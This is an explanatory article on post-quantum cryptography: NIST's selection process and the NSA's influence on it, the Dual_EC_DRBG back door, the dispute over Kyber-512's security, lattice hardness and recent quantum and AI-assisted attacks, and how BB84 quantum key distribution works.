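The selection was open enough for outsiders to test the algorithms, but NIST was less open than it had promised about how it chose among them. Internal records that Bernstein sued to get show that the NSA was more involved than NIST had told the public. He also claims that NIST overestimated the strength of ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of its key-exchange standard. That claim is partly right, but the size of the overestimate is still unsettled. There is no good evidence that anyone sabotaged the standards, but people had reason to check because NIST had once issued a standard with an apparent NSA back door.

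### A random-number generator with a spare key

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. It usually starts with a little true randomness and uses a fixed formula to stretch it into many numbers. In 2006 NIST standardized four such formulas, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied. Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It combines the state with Q to produce an output and with P to produce the next state.

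A toy version that uses remainders after division by 11 instead of curve points has the same weakness. If Q is 2, P is 8 and the state is 6, the output is 9 (the remainder of 2⁶) and the next state is 3 (the remainder of 8⁶). With realistic numbers, an outsider who saw the output could not work out either state. But whoever chose the constants may know that 8 = 2³. That person can cube the output to get 729, then divide by 11 to get the remainder 3, which is the next state. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces, including secret keys.

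In the real generator, a secret number d, where P = dQ, takes the place of the exponent 3. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how they and several colleagues tested whether this would work on encrypted web connections. They replaced P and Q in common software with points for which they knew d, then recovered the connections' keys. The easiest attack took less than three seconds on a small cluster, and others took an hour or more.

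The history is also suspicious. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q that would have made it much harder for the designers to know d, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept the generator, and its certification rules required products to use the NSA's points.

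In September 2013 the New York Times reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. The case is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published d.

NIST withdrew the generator. In 2014 a panel of outside experts advised NIST to build enough expertise of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST promised a more open process, and its 2016 policy listed transparency, openness and technical merit among its principles, but federal law still required it to consult the NSA.

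*NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, Bernstein's selection from the records he later obtained, quotes an internal NIST account of this period that lists "Managed the PR and Reputational issues" as an achievement. Bernstein takes this to mean that NIST's real goal was to protect its reputation. But the same passage also mentions publishing the related work and resetting NIST's dealings with the NSA, so it does not prove that the reforms were only for show.

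### What the lawsuits brought out

NIST ran much of the post-quantum contest in public, but it kept its own deliberations private. In 2020 it acknowledged receiving feedback from the NSA and said this "did not change any of our decisions".

Bernstein requested NIST's records on 16 March 2022 under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond. *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (Bernstein, 2022) announced his lawsuit that August. It was his second against the US government, after a 1990s case about export controls on encryption software. NIST produced its first records only after he sued, about half a year after the request, according to *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, the MuckRock page for his follow-up request.

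In January 2023 Bernstein asked for the records behind NIST's assessment of Kyber-512, the scheme that became ML-KEM-512. He sued again that October. The docket for *Bernstein v. National Institute of Standards and Technology et al* (U.S. District Court, 2023) shows that the government expected to start releasing those records in late June 2024, 17 months after the request. The entries up to 31 July 2024 are procedural steps and status reports, with no ruling on whether NIST had broken the law.

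One of the released papers, from 2016, lists ten NSA employees on NIST's post-quantum team, more than the number from NIST itself. Other papers mention meetings that year with the NSA and its British counterpart. Dustin Moody, who led the project, wrote that NIST's "NSA friends" had offered a perspective he thought NIST had been lacking. In February 2018 the NSA praised lattice schemes as well studied in a document it sent to NIST.

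A name on a list does not show what that person did, and many academic cryptographers also favored lattices. The records about NewHope, a close relative of Kyber that NIST eliminated in 2020, are better evidence of influence. Morgan Stern, an NSA employee, sent NIST a sentence claiming that, "in a technical sense", NewHope's security was never better than Kyber's. NIST's public report included nearly the same sentence. Bernstein considers the argument mathematically wrong. NIST had other reasons for dropping NewHope, including its lack of a medium-strength version, so the sentence may not have changed the result. But NIST had described the NSA's contribution as minor editorial feedback, and this sentence was part of the technical case against a candidate. If NIST had named the source, readers could have considered it when examining the argument.

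### Did the criteria change?

Bernstein has a stake in the outcome. In *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Bernstein, 2020), he wrote on behalf of the team behind NTRU Prime, a lattice scheme that lost to Kyber. He also helped design SPHINCS+, which NIST chose, and Classic McEliece, which it did not.

In a blog post on 3 October 2023, Bernstein (2023) accused NIST of repeatedly changing its criteria in Kyber's favor. In its 2016 call for submissions, NIST had treated flexibility as an advantage. Kyber comes in three sizes with large gaps between them, while NTRU Prime and NTRU, a separate lattice scheme, can have many sizes. But in 2020 NIST said that "too many parameter sets" made evaluation harder, and it never answered when he asked how many were too many. NIST had also told teams in the call to concentrate on security levels 1 to 3 and offer something stronger as a precaution. In 2020 it began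 to "strongly encourage" a level 5 version, and it criticized NTRU for lacking one and NTRU Prime for its narrow range of strengths.

Some changes are reasonable in a contest that lasts six years, and having fewer versions means less to test. NIST's treatment of NTRU-509, the smallest version of NTRU, is harder to defend. Its keys and ciphertexts are 699 bytes each, smaller than Kyber-512's. NIST's 2022 selection report left NTRU-509 out of its comparisons because it reached security level 1 only if the cost of an attacker's memory access counted. A few months later, NIST counted that cost when it defended Kyber-512. NIST explained that the report had followed the levels the teams claimed, but Bernstein, who did not design NTRU, points out that both teams had relied on memory costs. A consistent rule might still have excluded NTRU-509, because by the usual rough estimate an attack on it takes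 about 4,000 times fewer steps than one on Kyber-512, but NIST should have shown that the same rule kept Kyber-512 in.

Bernstein also argues that NTRU would have been available sooner, because NIST's patent license for Kyber did not take effect until 2024. Until then, attackers could keep recording traffic to decrypt later.

### Adding or multiplying

The best attacks on Kyber use sieving, which searches enormous lists of lattice points for short ones. Each step requires computing and fetching data from memory, and fetching is slow when the memory is huge. In April 2022 an Israeli group called MATZOV estimated that breaking Kyber-512 would take 2¹³⁷ operations, not counting memory access. That is 64 times fewer than the 2¹⁴³ that NIST's level 1 requires.

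In December 2022 NIST replied that memory access would more than make up the difference. It cited figures from the NTRU and NTRU Prime teams that it thought would add 20 to 40 bits of security. Each added bit doubles the work an attack requires. Bernstein took this to mean that NIST was multiplying 2¹³⁷ by 2⁴⁰, at the higher figure, to get 2¹⁷⁷. He objected to the multiplication because the 2⁴⁰ measured the work of accessing memory in each step, and a step also contains many operations that need no new data.

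Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps, and each step performs 50 operations and one data fetch that is equivalent to another 200 operations. The total is 1,000 × (50 + 200), or 250,000 operations. Multiplying the 50 by the 200 instead of adding them gives 10 million, as if every operation needed its own data fetch. If the security target is a million operations, the scheme fails by the first calculation but passes easily by the second.

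NIST's Ray Perlner answered in *Re: Kyber security level?* (2023), a thread on NIST's public mailing list. He argued that the usual count of steps, 2¹¹⁸ for Kyber-512, leaves out some work, such as repeated runs of the sieve, that increases memory access as well as computing. The cryptographer Chris Peikert agreed and called Bernstein's accusation "categorically incorrect". In the small example, they are arguing that the attack might really take 4,000 steps, which would raise the correct total to a million.

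Bernstein had already accepted that extra steps multiply the work of accessing memory. The remaining dispute was over how much of the computing came from extra steps and how much from more work inside each step. The Kyber team's 2020 estimate was 2¹⁵¹ operations, which is 2³³ times the simple step count. Using the NTRU Prime team's estimate for memory, access would be equivalent to about 2¹⁵⁴ operations if that whole factor came from work inside the steps, and about 2¹⁸⁷ if it all came from extra steps. MATZOV's attack reduced the operation count by a factor of 2¹⁴. If memory access fell by the same factor, the range would be 2¹⁴⁰ to 2¹⁷³, or from an eighth of the level 1 benchmark to about a billion times the benchmark.

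Perlner acknowledged that NIST had not done the full analysis. Peikert found NIST's conclusion plausible but had not seen a detailed calculation either. Bernstein was right that NIST could not apply the whole 40 bits to every operation without showing that nearly all the extra work came from extra steps. But when he compared 2¹⁵¹ with 2¹⁵⁴, he left out the extra steps, which made Kyber-512 look weaker than it probably is. Perlner also emphasized that the NTRU Prime figure was only one of several imperfect estimates, and that it probably overstated how much memory use adds to the difficulty of an attack.

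On 13 October, ten days after the thread began, Perlner wrote that nobody but Bernstein seemed to see a significant error and that NIST would stop taking part. Three days later another participant, Oscar Smith, made the same point about adding the costs within a step and asked both sides for the actual figures. Some people may have stayed silent out of fear. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, reported that a colleague disagreed with Bernstein but was afraid of being publicly labeled stupid. Bernstein replied that people who agreed with him were afraid to comment too.

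The estimates have also kept changing. Bernstein and Tung Chou found a way to cut almost 10 bits from the operation count for one main part of the attack, which Bernstein explains in a blog post on "clumping" (Bernstein, 2023). NIST had described the attack's memory access as "apparently unstructured", meaning that it follows no useful pattern. In December 2023, Bernstein's *Structure of memory access in sieving* pointed to new work on exploiting a pattern, which could reduce the resources needed for memory access.

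Mattsson thought it made no practical difference whether Kyber-512 was slightly weaker than AES-128, because the attack needs an impossible amount of memory. He wanted NIST to standardize it because its small keys leave room for other data in a network packet. By Bernstein's own estimate, even 2¹⁴⁰ operations would be about 500 million times what Bitcoin miners did in 2022. Bernstein is concerned that attacks on lattices keep improving while recorded traffic may have to stay secret for decades. Anyone who shares this concern can use ML-KEM-768, which is considerably stronger and adds about 700 bytes to each key exchange.

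### Was anything sabotaged?

*New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that Bernstein had accused the NSA of putting secret weaknesses into the new standards. In a post the following month, Bernstein (2023) denied saying so. He considered a back door in Kyber "much less plausible" than the NSA promoting algorithms weak enough for it to break. DES is a precedent, since the NSA had encouraged its short key. Bernstein later took his objections to the body that writes internet standards.

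Kyber is unlikely to contain a back door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Its designers were mostly cryptographers at European universities and companies, and it has no fixed point like Q in which someone could hide a secret relationship. For each new key, the software generates a large table of public numbers from a random seed.

Koblitz and Menezes argue that the NSA would not recommend a system other countries could learn to break. That argument also counts against a flaw in the whole design. It does not rule out a weakness limited to the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, because the NSA requires the largest, ML-KEM-1024, for US national security systems. But Bernstein has no direct evidence that the agency can break even ML-KEM-512. The records he highlights show that the NSA gave undisclosed advice in favor of Kyber, which it could have done simply because it thought Kyber was good.

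Evaluators for Japan's cryptography review project, CRYPTREC (2026), judged that ML-KEM has adequate security margins and suits government systems if programmers protect it against attacks on the implementation. They could consider only publicly known attacks, so their finding is better evidence that NIST didn't make a careless mistake than that the NSA isn't keeping an attack secret.

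## Why trust lattice problems against algorithms nobody has found yet?

Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, so even an honest and careful selection could have picked schemes that someone will later learn to break. Confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA comes from decades of failed attacks and from theorems that exclude some kinds of weakness. That justifies using them, but only with a margin for error and a plan for replacing them. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens the case for structured lattices, although at the sizes in use it is far slower than previously known attacks.

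### Equations with errors

A lattice is the set of points you can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of a few fixed arrows. The arrows (8, 5) and (5, 3), for example, reach every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. Repeatedly subtracting the shorter arrow from the longer one gives shorter arrows for the same lattice, first (3, 2), then (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). This is quick in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest arrows, or the lattice point closest to a given target, in several hundred dimensions.

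Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, hides a lattice problem in a set of equations. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The owner of the secret picks random rows of coefficients, works out the exact value for each row, and changes every value by one.

| Public row | Exact value | Error | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
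| (2, 7) | 2×3 + 7×5 = 41, which leaves 7 | +1 | 8 |
| (4, 1) | 4×3 + 1×5 = 17, which leaves 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (1, 6) | 1×3 + 6×5 = 33, which leaves 16 | −1 | 15 |

Anyone could find the secret (a, b) from the exact values with school algebra. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 13b = 14, so b = 5 and a = 3. The published values give 13b = 15 instead. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 4 here, because 13 × 4 = 52 leaves a remainder of 1. The error of 1 therefore grows to 4, and b comes out as 9 instead of 5. The three possible pairs of equations give (15, 9), (9, 1) and (7, 7), all of which are wrong.

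An attacker could still try all 289 possible secrets and find that only (3, 5) gives results within one of every published value. ML-KEM-512 has 512 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329. Guessing is hopeless at that size, and elimination combines so many errors that the result is effectively random.

If you treat the three values as coordinates, the exact values for every possible secret, repeated every 17 units in each direction, form a three-dimensional lattice. The point (7, 0, 16) belongs to the lattice, and the published point (8, 1, 15) is close to it. Finding the secret means finding the lattice point closest to the published one.

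To send a bit to the owner of the secret, you add some of the published equations together. Adding the first two gives the row (6, 8) and the value 9. To send a 0, you send the row and the 9 unchanged. To send a 1, you first add 8, about half of 17, to the value, which gives 17, or 0 modulo 17. The owner knows that the exact value for (6, 8) is 7 and subtracts it. The result is close to zero (2) if you sent a 0 and close to half of 17 (10) if you sent a 1. In a full-sized scheme, an eavesdropper who doesn't know the secret cannot tell the two cases apart.

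ML-KEM works in much the same way. One side publishes the equations, and the other chooses 256 random bits, hides them in a combination of those equations with fresh errors, and sends the result. Both sides then derive their shared key from those bits.

### What the structure saves

In the toy example, each row gives one equation. A structured lattice gets several equations from one row by treating its numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, we can multiply 2 + 7x by the secret 3 + 5x and replace x² with −1. The constant term is then 2×3 − 7×5, which leaves 5 modulo 17, and the coefficient of x is 7×3 + 2×5, which leaves 14. The pair (2, 7) therefore gives two equations, with rows (2, −7) and (7, 2).

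ML-KEM uses polynomials with 256 coefficients (the ring degree, n) and replaces x²⁵⁶ with −1, so each polynomial equation stands for 256 ordinary ones. The number of secret polynomials, called the rank (k), varies by version. *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (2026) lists ranks of 2, 3 and 4, all with the same degree. Cryptographers call the underlying problem Ring-LWE when the rank is 1 and Module-LWE when it is higher.

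A single polynomial can also hide 256 bits at once, which accounts for most of the saving. An ML-KEM-768 public key takes up 1,184 bytes. It consists of three polynomials, with 12 bits for each coefficient, and a 32-byte seed from which anyone can generate the rows. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that NIST considered but did not choose, needs 15,632 bytes at the same security level, about 13 times as much.

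Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking why NIST would "dance on the ledge" when it could accept larger keys and a safer problem. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. One practical answer is that an ML-KEM-768 key fits in a single internet packet, while a FrodoKEM key of the same strength needs about eleven. This is a good reason to prefer ML-KEM for most web traffic, but a weak one for a small amount of data that must stay secret for fifty years.

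### What the theorems promise

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random lattice problems can be generated so that anyone who could solve a reasonable share of them could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related size, including the hardest. So if the worst cases are hard, a random key is hard to break too. Factoring lacks this guarantee, and some RSA keys are easy to break because of an unlucky choice of primes. Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE in 2005. His proof converts an LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so the guarantee holds only if those problems are hard for quantum computers.

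These proofs are called worst-case reductions, and their guarantee weakens with real numbers. Suppose a reduction turns a program that breaks a cryptosystem in T steps into one that solves a lattice problem on any lattice in 2¹⁰⁰ × T steps. Even if the hardest lattices need 2¹⁵⁰ steps, this shows only that breaking the cryptosystem takes at least 2⁵⁰ steps, which an attacker could feasibly run. Aggarwal and Jin (2026) call the classic reductions "notoriously lossy". They note that even if the worst lattice problems take exponential time, the reductions show only that solving LWE takes at least subexponential time.

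ML-KEM is also outside the range the theorem covers. With 768 unknowns, Regev's proof requires errors that are typically around 20 in size. The errors in an ML-KEM-768 key are never larger than 2, because larger ones would make decryption fail too often or need bigger keys.

According to *Beyond LWE*, Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved a worst-case reduction for Module-LWE, but it starts from module lattices, which have this polynomial structure. If problems on all module lattices turned out to be easy to solve, the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing. The theorems are therefore best understood as evidence that the general design has no hidden class of weak keys, but they do not show how large a key needs to be.

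A proof that LWE is hard would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. It would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, because anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to LWE. Even a proof that P and NP differ would probably not prove that LWE is hard, because the approximate lattice problems behind these theorems are probably not among the hardest in NP.

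### Estimating the best attack

Designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need. Most of these attacks use lattice reduction, which extends the repeated subtraction in the two-dimensional example. The usual method, BKZ, works on one block of dimensions at a time. It finds the shortest arrow there, uses it to improve the whole set of arrows, and moves on to the next block. Larger blocks produce shorter arrows but take much longer.

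By the usual rough count, searching a block of β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. An attack on ML-KEM-512 needs blocks of about 400 dimensions, which gives the 2¹¹⁸ steps cited in the dispute over Kyber-512. In 2008 the best exponent was 0.415β, so the same attack would have taken about 2¹⁶⁸ steps. The best quantum version lowers the exponent from 0.292β to about 0.257β, or around 2¹⁰⁴ steps. So far, ordinary mathematical progress has reduced the security of lattices more than quantum computing has.

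Most of these estimates are theoretical. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) points out that such estimates may overlook what happens when someone runs an attack. They can also be wrong if they leave out a better attack.

The estimates usually treat a structured problem as if it were an unstructured one of the same size, because nobody knows how to use the structure. Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, showed that this is wrong for some realistic parameters, where symmetries of the polynomials allow attacks strictly better than the best corresponding attack on plain LWE. De Perthuis and Trenkić (2026), in *Refined modelling of the primal attack, and variants against Module-Learning with Errors*, found that using the structure also speeds up lattice reduction in some rings. The speedup applies when the ring's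 discriminant, which measures how densely its elements are packed, is smaller than dᵈ for a ring of degree d. The discriminant of ML-KEM's ring is exactly dᵈ, right at the threshold, so the speedup does not apply to ML-KEM.

### Three earlier alarms

The first serious quantum attacks on structured lattices worked in the simplest case, ideal lattices, which have rank 1. Many of these lattices consist of all the multiples of one polynomial, the generator. In 2014, *A quantum algorithm for computing the unit group*, by Eisenträger, Hallgren and colleagues, extended the ideas behind Shor's algorithm to find the units of a number system, the elements that have an inverse within it. Related methods find a generator of an ideal lattice. This generator is usually very long, but it differs only by a unit from the short generator an attacker needs, and an ordinary computer can often remove that unit.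 The same year, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that they had abandoned their own scheme, Soliloquy, because a quantum computer could recover its keys this way.

Later work extended the attack to other ideal lattices, but the arrows it finds are about 2^√n times longer than the shortest. For n = 256, that is roughly 65,000 times longer, ignoring smaller factors, which is too long to threaten ML-KEM. ML-KEM also uses module lattices of rank at least 2, not ideal lattices, which have rank 1. Still, cryptographers knew before NIST's contest began that a quantum computer could exploit the structure of some lattices.

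On 10 April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE without any special structure. By Regev's theorem, the algorithm would also have found vectors within a factor of about n^4.5 of the shortest in every n-dimensional lattice. The cryptographer Nigel Smart noted in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that most of the algorithms NIST had selected depend on LWE. Chen's method needed errors that were small compared with the modulus, and ML-KEM's were still too large for it, but few people expected that limit to hold after such a large advance.

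Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen acknowledged that he could not fix it and withdrew the claim, but left the paper online in case its techniques were useful elsewhere. *Exact Coset Sampling* (2025) is one attempt to build on them. A comment quoted in Schneier's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) had pointed out that earlier quantum algorithms for lattices had also turned out to be wrong or to work only in special cases.

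The pattern repeated in August 2026, when Daniel Simon claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) to solve a problem that Regev had linked to lattices two decades earlier. People took the claim seriously because Simon's earlier work had inspired Shor's algorithm. Within about nine days, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the new algorithm could not work. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that the algorithm discards too much of the information it measures, so a better analysis could not fix it.

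Experts checked both claimed attacks within days, which is reassuring about the review process. But the failure of both attacks is weak evidence that lattice cryptography is safe, because a flawed attack shows only that one approach doesn't work.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, and this time the main result held up. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research. Anthropic had given drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

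The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for module lattices over rings of the kind ML-KEM uses, where the degree is a power of two. For any fixed rank, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). The exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. The O hides a constant multiplier, which the table sets to 1 to compare this growth with a polynomial and an exponential.

| Ring degree n | n³ (polynomial) | n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2ⁿ (exponential) |
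|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The multiplier is much larger than 1. If it were 1, breaking ML-KEM would take something like 2⁶⁴ quantum operations. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would take. The estimate was far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even for ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44 and with assumptions that favor the attacker.

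The number is so large because the multiplier in the formula's exponent is large. Since 256 is 2⁸, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 256¹²⁵. The logarithm of 256 is only 8, so the multiplier must be more than 15 to reach an exponent of 125. The multiplier also rises with the rank, as some polynomial in k, so the running time grows exponentially as designers add more polynomials. The known attacks on ML-KEM-512 take about 2¹⁴⁰ operations or more, and the new algorithm would need a multiplier of about 2 to compete with them.

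At this size the attack is slower than blind guessing. Each of the 512 secret numbers in an ML-KEM-512 key has seven possible values, from −3 to 3. Grover's algorithm could search all 7⁵¹² combinations in about 2⁷¹⁹ steps, which is also impossible but far fewer than the attack's 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the attack's running time at longer than the life of the galaxy.

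The new algorithm gains its advantage as the ring degree increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and add security by raising the rank, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs. Falcon, the scheme behind the unfinished FN-DSA standard, has a low rank and adds security by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024. Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of all three in light of the result, and Falcon's design gives the most reason to do so.

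Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that cryptographers could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. After reading it, he added in an update that Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026) that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can slow the growth in required computation as rank increases. A good enough algorithm for rank 1 would, in principle, threaten higher ranks too. *Beyond LWE* cites a proof that a problem of rank k with modulus q converts into a rank 1 problem with modulus qᵏ, which for ML-KEM-768 is 3,329³, or about 37 billion. The algorithm would have to handle that large modulus and the larger errors the conversion produces.

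The review group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical threat and concluded that it could not. It said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but still called them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". Both statements are reasonable. Before November, no known quantum algorithm gained so much from this structure, and cryptographers have had less than a month to work on the one that now does.

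### Better news for unstructured lattices

According to the review group, the other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography that uses unstructured lattices, which lack the polynomial structure. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on those lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream schemes that use either kind of lattice.

The group considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A model's lack of progress on them is stronger evidence if the same model found a new attack on structured lattices, since that shows it was capable of original work in the field. A failed search that lasted months is also much stronger evidence than one that lasted a weekend. The group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they devoted to each.

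Theoretical attacks on unstructured lattices have progressed too. An attack takes subexponential time if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the size of the problem. According to *Wagner's Algorithm Provably Runs in Subexponential Time for SIS^∞*, Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed a slightly subexponential attack on LWE in 2015, given enough equations. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that a subexponential attack works for some ranges of modulus and error, using only slightly more equations than unknowns.

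"Slightly" is accurate because Hu's exponent grows like n/ln ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. When n doubles from 512 to 1,024, ln ln n rises only from 1.83 to 1.94, so the exponent grows by a factor of 1.89 instead of 2. Hu adds that the proof assumes independent rows, so it does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

### Attacks from a refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, a result about 3-SAT, from another part of computer science, led to more attacks of this kind. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm found by an internal AI system and published a computer-checked version of the proof (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental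 rule of computer science?*). Anthropic's Claude produced another subexponential algorithm nine days after OpenAI's first preprint, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

One form of OpenAI's proof uses tensor networks, which are diagrams of small tables joined by edges that each carry a 0 or a 1. Contracting a network means adding up the results for every way of filling in the edges. For a suitable network, this total is the number of solutions to the problem. Trying every possibility for s edges would take 2ˢ steps, but *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) states a theorem that reduces this to about 2^(O(s/√log s)).

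Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, applied the idea to lattices. He names ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from himself. The attack represents Ring-LWE as a tensor network and contracts it to find the secret. The ring structure helps because the number of edges in a network for multiplying two polynomials grows only in proportion to their length. The basic version assumes that the secret contains only zeros and ones and that the modulus is a power of two. Neither is true of ML-KEM, though later parts of the paper cover other cases.

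For now, these attacks are only of theoretical interest. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) extracts the hidden constants from the tensor proof. For 3-SAT problems with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the proof's guaranteed running time is longer than the time needed to try all 2ⁿ possibilities, unless the problem's size is a number with more than 300 million digits. ML-KEM has at most 1,024 unknowns. Smart therefore gives no size at which the lattice attack would beat the usual methods.

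These attacks weaken one argument for lattices. Cryptographers often expected the best attacks to stay exponential, partly because so many other problems seemed to require exponential time. That expectation has had less support since October 2026. ML-KEM's security depends on how much computation an attack needs at the sizes ML-KEM actually uses, and a theorem about enormous problems doesn't show whether that amount is large or small.

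### Acting on an assumption nobody can prove

The easiest precaution is to use a larger key. The review group advises people adopting the NIST standards to use the highest security level each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes to a key exchange. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports tests in which each operation took only four or five microseconds longer. A larger key protects against gradual improvements in attacks, like the drop from 0.415β to 0.292β, and helps against the new quantum algorithm, which needs steeply more computation as the rank increases. It would not help against an attack like the one on SIKE, which broke the largest version within a day.

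Protection against a sudden break requires standards that rely on different mathematics. The group wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more of them, even if some are less efficient. FrodoKEM would be a sensible addition because the new algorithm doesn't affect it, but it would not have been enough if Chen had been right, since his algorithm didn't need structured lattices. HQC, NIST's code-based backup, differs more from ML-KEM than FrodoKEM does. But HQC also hides its secret in linear equations with errors, so an attack on either HQC or ML-KEM might give researchers ideas for attacking the other. For signatures, the hash-based SLH-DSA relies on mathematics unrelated to lattices.

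The remaining precaution is cryptographic agility, which means designing systems so that their owners can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data than ML-KEM is. A company can follow both this advice and the review group's by leaving its working systems alone, choosing larger keys for new ones and making sure it can replace the algorithms in both.

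Agility works better for signatures than for encryption, because switching quickly away from ML-KEM would not protect traffic an adversary had already recorded. Data that must stay secret for decades therefore needs extra protection from the start, either larger keys or a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with a scheme from another family.

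## Would quantum key distribution be a safer defense?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) would not be a safer defense for most users. It lets two sites agree on a key by sending single photons, the smallest units of light. The key's secrecy depends on physics, so no later mathematical discovery could expose it. But QKD needs a link with special hardware, commercial systems reach only about 100 km, and QKD cannot confirm who is at the other end. Researchers have also stolen keys through flaws in the devices. A few organizations may still want QKD as an extra layer on fixed links that carry long-lived secrets.

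### Agreeing on a key with eight photons

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first QKD protocol, BB84, in 1984, ten years before Shor's algorithm. It is still the most common QKD protocol, according to the *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an interview study for Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT.

The sender, Alice, encodes each bit in a photon's polarization, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. She has two ways to do this, called bases. In the straight basis (+), horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal basis (×), 45° means 0 and 135° means 1. If the receiver, Bob, measures a photon in the basis Alice used, he reads her bit correctly. If he uses the other basis, he gets 0 or 1 at random, and the measurement erases the original polarization.

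For each photon, Alice picks a random bit and a random basis, and Bob picks a random basis.

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's basis | + | × | + | × | + | × | × | + |
| Bob's basis | + | + | + | × | × | + | × | × |
| Bob's result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

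Alice and Bob then tell each other which bases they used, but not the bits. They can do this over an ordinary channel that anyone can read. Their bases match for photons 1, 3, 4 and 7, so they keep those bits, 0101, and throw away the rest. On average, they keep half the bits.

An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy a photon and measure the copy later, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. She can intercept each photon, measure it and send Bob a replacement, but she has to guess the basis. Suppose she guesses right for photons 1 and 4 and wrong for 3 and 7. Bob still reads 1 and 4 correctly, but his results for 3 and 7 each have an even chance of being wrong. Over many photons, Eve guesses wrong half the time and half of those guesses cause an error, so 25% of the kept bits are wrong.

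Alice and Bob reveal some of the kept bits and compare them to look for errors. The chance that Eve causes no error in n test bits is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 32% for four bits but about one in three trillion for 100.

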